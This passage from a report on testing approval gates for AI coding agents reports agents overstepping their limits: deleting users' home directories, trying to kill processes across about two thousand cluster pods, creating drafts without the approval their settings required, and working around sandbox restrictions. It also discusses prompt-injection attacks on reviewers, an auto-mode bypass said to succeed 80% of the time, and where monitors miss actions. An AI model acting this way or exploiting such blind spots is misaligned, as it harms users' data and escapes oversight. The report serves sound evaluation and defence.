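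The sample is also small. With 8 successes in 11 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 43% to 90%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, it could be one line in a list of thousands. In CAPER's larger test, about a third of the hidden-harm tasks still ended in harm when the agent alone decided what to undo. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that an agent's self-correction is useful but shouldn't replace the user's review.

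### How many prompts YoloFS saves

Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying, reading or deleting a file. The last three columns show the average number of times the user had to respond before the agent could continue:

| Setup | Tasks completed | Files inside the project | Files outside the project | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
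| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the prompts in Claude Code but did no better than Codex, whose sandbox also lets the agent edit project files freely. However, a bad edit inside the project changes the real file immediately in Codex, while YoloFS still lets the user discard it.

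The figures probably make YoloFS look somewhat more convenient than it is. They leave out the final review, which takes time even though the agent isn't waiting. The researchers also told all the agents to use shell commands, which makes Claude Code prompt more often in Manual mode. Someone using auto mode would already see few prompts, so their main benefit would be the ability to undo changes.

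YoloFS is limited to Linux and currently works only with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. It seems to have little effect on speed, since reads and writes of a large staged file ran within about 2% of the normal rate.

### What nobody can undo

Among the 207 public reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Staging could in principle help with the first two groups, if the user notices the problem before committing the changes. It can't help with a secret that has already left the machine. Replacing a leaked password limits further damage, but the user can't take back anything an attacker has already copied.

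YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't reverse what an agent does on an outside service. Some services have their own ways to recover. For example, a database administrator can restore a backup, although that may lose everything users entered since the backup.

Recoverability is therefore best used to choose which actions need an approval prompt. The agent can edit staged files without asking, but it must get approval before reading a private key or contacting an outside service.

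### How two organisations set up their agents

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes how it restricts Codex for its own staff. PegasusAI Studio serves researchers who share computing facilities. Both let routine work run without prompts, but they differ in who answers the remaining requests and in what they record:

| | Codex at OpenAI | PegasusAI Studio, default settings |
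|---|---|---|
| Runs without approval | Work inside the sandbox, selected harmless commands, connections to approved domains | Reads, edits in the user's workflow and data folders |
| Needs approval | Other actions outside the sandbox, connections to unfamiliar domains | Writes elsewhere in the home directory, every workflow submission |
| Who usually answers | An automated reviewer | The user |
| What it logs | User prompts, approval decisions, results of tool calls, network decisions | Usage by each user, failed runs and what happened next |
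| What it logs only with consent | Nothing listed | Conversations and the details of tool calls, including shell commands |

OpenAI's managed settings permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, so staff can't switch to full access when they get tired of approval prompts. The sample rules let Codex view GitHub pull requests and inspect Kubernetes systems without approval. These commands don't change anything, but system logs can contain passwords or customer data, so letting an agent read them still carries some risk.

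The network settings allow OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, and block Pastebin, a site where people share text publicly. For web searches, Codex may use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages. The automated reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if it decides the user has sufficiently authorised that action.

OpenAI also uses its logs to investigate incidents. Ordinary security software might report that Codex started a suspicious program, but not why. A separate AI agent then reads the user's request, the tool calls and the approval decisions, and sends its analysis to the security team. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents this has found. The logs also show how often the network rules block access or trigger a prompt, which helps OpenAI find rules that interfere with normal work before people look for ways around them.

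Studio gives more weight to privacy. It keeps the text of users' conversations only if they agree, and treats an answer it can't read as a refusal. This can make accidents harder to investigate. The scheduler records an agent's job as the user's own, so if the user hasn't agreed to share the details, the facility can see whose account submitted a harmful job but may not be able to tell which commands led to it, or whether the agent or the user chose them.

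Studio's developers don't think they have enough evidence to let agents submit workflows without asking. They plan to learn from failed runs, after which Studio records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the workflow then ran successfully and whether the user says the suggestion fixed the problem. When they described the system, they had no feedback to analyse, and most users were the developers themselves and their collaborators. The records would also cover only whether a repair got the workflow running again, so a repair that worked by deleting someone's data could still count in favour of giving the agent more freedom.

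## How to test a gate as it is actually used

It makes more sense to test a configuration than a product, because the same product may require approval for nearly every command on one developer's laptop and for none on a colleague's. A configuration includes the model, the harness version, the permission mode, the saved rules, the reviewer, the sandbox and the credentials the agent can access.

### One product, several levels of autonomy

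*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the agent works alone and the user only observes. Its entry for Anthropic's coding agent, *Claude Code*, gives a range of L1 to L4. In plan mode the agent is close to a simple chatbot, and with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking anyone.

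The entry also lists running commands and editing files as actions that need the user's permission. That was a fair description of the default in 2025, but by November 2026 it no longer described most new interactive sessions, although the product's name had not changed.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't run the agents, so the levels describe what the settings permit. They argue that testing the underlying model isn't enough, because a safety evaluation depends on which tools an agent has and how much autonomy it gets in use. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, the developer's safety report, for the agent itself.

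In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted people's files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said this happened most often when Codex ran in Full Access mode, without the sandbox or automated review. The model was trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. A tester who ran Codex only in its recommended sandbox might never have seen this. The statement doesn't include the number of sessions in each setup, so we can't calculate how often deletions happened in either.

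### A worked example

The formula P(stopped) = r × (n + q × d) × h shows how much the configuration can matter. For a dangerous Python script, which a broad allow rule would cover, the formula reduces to q × d if the command always reaches the gate (r = 1), no deny rule matches it (n = 0) and every refusal holds (h = 1).

In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Suppose that 48% of the others had a broad rule, which is the higher reading of Anthropic's figures. The share of cases in which the gate asks a reviewer is then

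q = (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.48) = 0.39

For d, we can use the results of Anthropic's study with planted commands, which were 13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode. On the lower reading, 23.8% had a broad rule and q is 0.57. The table shows how many of the dangerous scripts the gate would stop:

| Reviewer and rules | If 48% have a broad rule | If 23.8% have a broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with broad rules in force | 5.3% | 7.8% |
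| A reviewer that catches 89%, with broad rules in force | 34.7% | 50.9% |
| The same reviewer, with broad rules set aside | 66.8% | 66.8% |

This example is illustrative, not a measured rate, but it shows why a reviewer's score can't be used as the gate's score. In the middle column, replacing the person with the better reviewer adds 29 percentage points, and setting the broad rules aside adds another 32. If the broad rules stayed in force, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 39% of the scripts. In the last row, 33% of the scripts still get through, and three quarters of those come from bypass sessions, where no reviewer sees them.

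The calculation assumes that people who use bypass mode are as likely as everyone else to have a broad rule. If 48% of all sessions had such a rule, including every bypass session, q would be 0.52 and the reviewer in the second row would stop 46%. If that 48% included no bypass sessions, q would be 0.27 and the reviewer would stop 24%.

It also assumes that dangerous scripts are equally common in every session. An agent in bypass mode may do more work because it never has to wait. If bypass sessions were twice as likely as others to contain the script, they would account for 40% of all such scripts, and the last row would fall to 53%. In addition, both values of d come from clearly dangerous commands.

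An organisation can replace these assumptions with its own counts. It should weight each configuration by the number of consequential actions agents take in it. Weighting by users or sessions would understate the effect of a few people who run agents without approval prompts all day.

### Separating the gate's effect from the model's

To find out what a gate adds, a tester has to keep the model the same and change only the gate. A prompt-injection test from July 2026 comes fairly close. Anthropic commissioned it from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which built 72 scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario 10 times for each model and mode, which makes 720 attempts:

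| Model and harness | Attacks that succeeded with no approval checks | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average (bypass mode) | 0% (auto mode) |

Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from Full Access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so part of that reduction may come from the sandbox, not the reviewer.

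The test shows almost nothing about the gate for the Claude models. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had only those two attacks left to prevent.

The biggest difference is between the rows. Claude models with no approval checks resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with a reviewer. The gap in the last column may come entirely from the models and the rest of the harness, so it doesn't show that auto mode is a better reviewer than Auto-review. Comparing the reviewers would require testing both with the same model.

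Other tests also suggest that the models differ. In a benchmark discussed in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks gave an average success rate of 3.77% for Sol. The three rates for Sol come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so none of them is the model's true rate.

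Even within one test, the refusal rate depends on which attacks are included. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving theft of secrets, uploads or remote code. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

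The Trajectory Labs test has several other limits. Anthropic paid for it. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so an attacker who tuned them on the actual target would probably do better. The agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the safeguards in each vendor's own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results.

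Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent tests. If each scenario is counted once, the result is compatible with auto mode failing in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger claimed worked 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code. Anthropic reports that after it strengthened auto mode, the safety company Apollo Research re-tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed.

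For some threats, the permission mode may make no difference. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) covers attacks by a malicious service that relays traffic between an agent and its model. The researchers compared permission modes within each of four coding agents, and no mode they tested, including Claude Code's auto mode, stopped the injected actions. They left out Claude Code's Manual mode because they were studying automated behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

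### A comparison of real sessions

To study how often ordinary work goes wrong, which attack tests can't measure, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured how severe the harm was. A reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate accidents from harm that users had requested.

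Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 100,000 sessions. The pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, and 63 of those contain serious unrequested harm. It flags 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts make a session more likely to be flagged, and 72 of those contain such harm. The percentages would match Anthropic's, yet auto mode would have more harmful sessions. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates needed to check.

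Users also chose their own modes at the time, so people who tried auto mode early may have had different tasks, better backups or more experience. "Manual approval" covers a range of gates, since a person in that mode may have a broad rule allowing Python commands. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't show that switching modes caused the difference.

Assigning the mode at random and counting harm in all sessions would be much more convincing. The August change of default is a partial substitute for random assignment, because many people began using auto mode without choosing it. Anthropic could compare the change in harm on individual and Team accounts with the change on Enterprise accounts, which kept Manual as their default for longer.

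### What restrictions cost

Stricter limits can also stop useful work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost for restrictions that the operating system enforces. They gave 12 combinations of model and harness the same 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three policies:

- In the open policy, the agent had full administrator rights, free network access and a writable filesystem.
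- The middle policy removed administrator rights.
- The strictest policy also limited network access to a fixed list of sites and made most of the filesystem read-only.

The setup had no approval prompts and no reviewer. The agents didn't know about the restrictions in advance, and a forbidden action simply failed.

Under the strictest policy, all 12 combinations completed fewer tasks at a higher cost per task. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. An organisation that chose a model using scores measured without restrictions might therefore find that the model completes fewer tasks and costs more than expected after the sandbox is tightened.

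The harness also affected the results. With no restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. This is another reason not to assume that a model's result in one configuration will hold in another.

On the 82 of 89 tasks that remained possible under the strictest policy, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early; more often, they ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. Attempts in which the network policy blocked something averaged 10.5 refusals. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and traced nearly all of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source.

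Davidovich and colleagues point out that they measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, not how much security they provided. A policy that lowers the success rate by 18 points might prevent a great deal of harm or almost none, so a full test has to measure both effects.

### Record the settings and check that they work

A test should start from the configurations people have, including the rules they saved months ago. Some researchers deliberately remove these settings. Wu and colleagues, for example, compared the CAPER reviewer with others by running Claude Code from an empty configuration directory, with memory, built-in skills and connections to outside tools turned off. This makes the comparison cleaner, but few people work that way.

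For each configuration, the tester should record:

- the versions of the harness, the agent's model and the reviewer's model
- the mode in which sessions start, and any later switches
- the allow, ask and deny rules from every settings file
- the sandbox and network limits
- the credentials that the agent can use
- whether anyone is present to answer a prompt

Unattended jobs and cloud sessions need their own records, because they may not use the laptop's settings.

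Reading an agent's configuration files isn't enough to know what they do, because their effect can depend on the installed version. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), which checks these files for risky settings, notes that Claude Code stopped honouring bypass mode from project and local settings in version 2.1.257. The same file can therefore turn off the approval prompts in an older installation but not in a newer one.

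Michael and Roesner checked settings in practice by asking an agent to do a task under one setting, repeating the request under each of the others in a fresh session, and then revoking the permission and trying again. In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". They confirmed the result in a new session. In Claude Cowork, an old task kept its permission to delete files after they had begun a new one, despite a warning that suggested otherwise.

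Resumed sessions and subagents each need a separate check. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the permission mode has three exceptions when a user resumes a session, and a main agent in auto mode overrides a subagent's own mode.

Operating system restrictions need similar checks. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tested that forbidden operations and attempts to get around the limits failed, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the run. Without these checks, a tester might blame the agent for damage that a sandbox should have prevented, when the sandbox had never started.

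### Measure coverage separately from the reviewer

The tester then needs a list of consequential actions from a source other than the gate's log, since that log omits actions that bypassed the gate. The operating system can record file changes and network connections, and servers can record deletions, payments and uploads. Comparing those records with the gate's log shows how many actions happened without a check.

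An independent test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues shows why this count should be separate from the reviewer's error rate. They examined 253 actions that changed something, in tasks where the user's authorisation was deliberately unclear. Of these, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting its classifier. Auto mode let through 81.0% of all the dangerous actions. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed.

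If all the dangerous edits inside the project got through, these rates imply that about 36% of the dangerous actions skipped the classifier. In the formula, q would be about 0.64 and d about 0.30, which gives the 19% that auto mode stopped. Sending every edit to the same classifier would have raised this only to about 30%, assuming it did equally well on edits. A perfect classifier with the same coverage would have stopped about 64%, so the classifier's misjudgements were a larger problem in this test than the actions that skipped it.

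The balance depended on the task. When agents had to clean up old files and resources, 92.9% of the dangerous actions got through, because the usual command was often unavailable and the agents edited the underlying files instead. A test that included only shell commands would have missed those edits. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks and tested an early version of auto mode, so their rates don't apply to everyday use in late 2026.

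### Plant dangerous actions late in long sessions

Real dangerous actions are too rare to measure quickly, so the tester has to plant some. To test a person in Manual mode, the tester should show at least 50 ordinary prompts before the dangerous one, because people are most attentive to the first few.

The tester should choose the test's position in the session at random before the session begins, counting by prompts rather than time, so that quick approvers aren't overrepresented among the late cases. Staff should know that tests take place but not when.

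Replacing the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's study, measures only d. Measuring the whole gate requires submitting the planted action as a tool call in an isolated copy of the user's setup, with the same mode and rules. This test may show that an allow rule lets the action through before any reviewer sees it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a public test of prompt injection for coding agents, shows how to test a gate without real damage. The agent works in a container with fake passwords and no network connection. If a fake password turns up where it shouldn't, the tester knows that the agent leaked it. A configuration that normally has network access also needs a simulated service, because otherwise an upload would fail even if the gate allowed it.

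The planted actions should include overeager steps and honest mistakes as well as attacks, with separate results for each. The test should also include long sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that analysing tool calls one at a time doesn't show how they combine over a session. In one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A short test with one file and one command wouldn't resemble that situation.

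About 100 planted actions are enough to estimate a gate's refusal rate to within 10 percentage points. A small team can't run 100 long sessions, but it can still find a very weak gate. If five out of five planted actions get through, the gate probably misses more than 55% of such actions.

### Count the harmless actions that the gate blocks

Each dangerous test case should have a harmless counterpart that looks much the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) creates such cases by keeping the request, policy and effect the same and changing only the evidence of authorisation. For example, a deployment might be allowed because the user has an active grant or because a colleague properly handed over the task. Without either, the same deployment is forbidden. A reviewer that refuses all three versions prevents the harm but fails to recognise permission, and one that accepts only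 the active grant will block tasks that colleagues have properly handed over.

A test needs enough harmless cases to estimate the false-positive rate. The UK AI Security Institute reports no false positives in CodeIPI, but the test has only ten harmless tasks. For a single run of one model, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 26%.

The rate at which a gate blocks harmless actions also depends heavily on the work. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed in their ambiguous tasks, compared with the 0.4% that Anthropic reported for its employees' tool calls. An organisation should therefore collect its harmless examples from its own projects.

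Small error rates add up over a session. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and checks 100 of them independently, about a third of sessions will contain at least one wrong block. At the software company Gusto, auto mode denied an action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the gate works, but someone would have to examine the denials to learn how many were correct.

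### Follow each denial to the end of the session

To check whether a refusal holds, the tester should let the agent continue and then inspect the result. If the gate blocked the agent from deleting a branch on the server, the branch should still be there when the session ends. The tester should also note whether the agent found a permitted alternative, asked the user, gave up or kept trying.

Some common measures record whether the reviewer refused an action but not what happened as a result of the whole session. In one of OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, the reviewer scored 96.1%, but Trębacz and colleagues counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. If an agent uploaded a password at step 10 and the reviewer refused a deletion at step 30, the session would count as caught even though the password had already leaked. To measure outcomes, the tester would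 count the leaked password and the files saved from deletion separately.

The test should measure whether the agent finished the user's task, how long it took and what it cost. Automatic checks of the finished work can also be wrong. In one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, the original check failed all 36 runs under the strictest policy because it looked for a tool in only one folder. After they changed it to accept the agent's own working folder, 80.6% of the runs passed. Without that correction, they would have blamed the policy for the check's errors.

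### Test again after every change

A new model, a new default or a new allow rule can make an old test result obsolete. In its release notes for July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as a replacement. It told users to update saved settings, managed configurations and scheduled tasks. Each of those updates changes the agent behind the gate, even if every permission rule stays the same.

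Documentation can also go out of date quickly. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* was checked against version 2.1.246 in late August 2026. When it was next checked, against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, its account of which plans start in auto mode had to be corrected.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes that companies can release a new monitor to review an agent's actions without releasing a new model, and proposes further tests whenever a new monitor version ships or the risk from models rises. An organisation can reuse the same planted actions to see whether anything got worse, but it should add some that nobody has used for tuning, because the gate may improve only on the familiar examples.

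Changes that users make are harder to notice, since one click on "don't ask again" can alter a configuration. Comparing the active rules each week would catch many of these changes. OpenAI also tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer refuses, how long reviews take and how often users override them. If requests suddenly drop while agents do the same amount of work, someone may have added a broad rule or widened the sandbox, and that configuration needs a new test.
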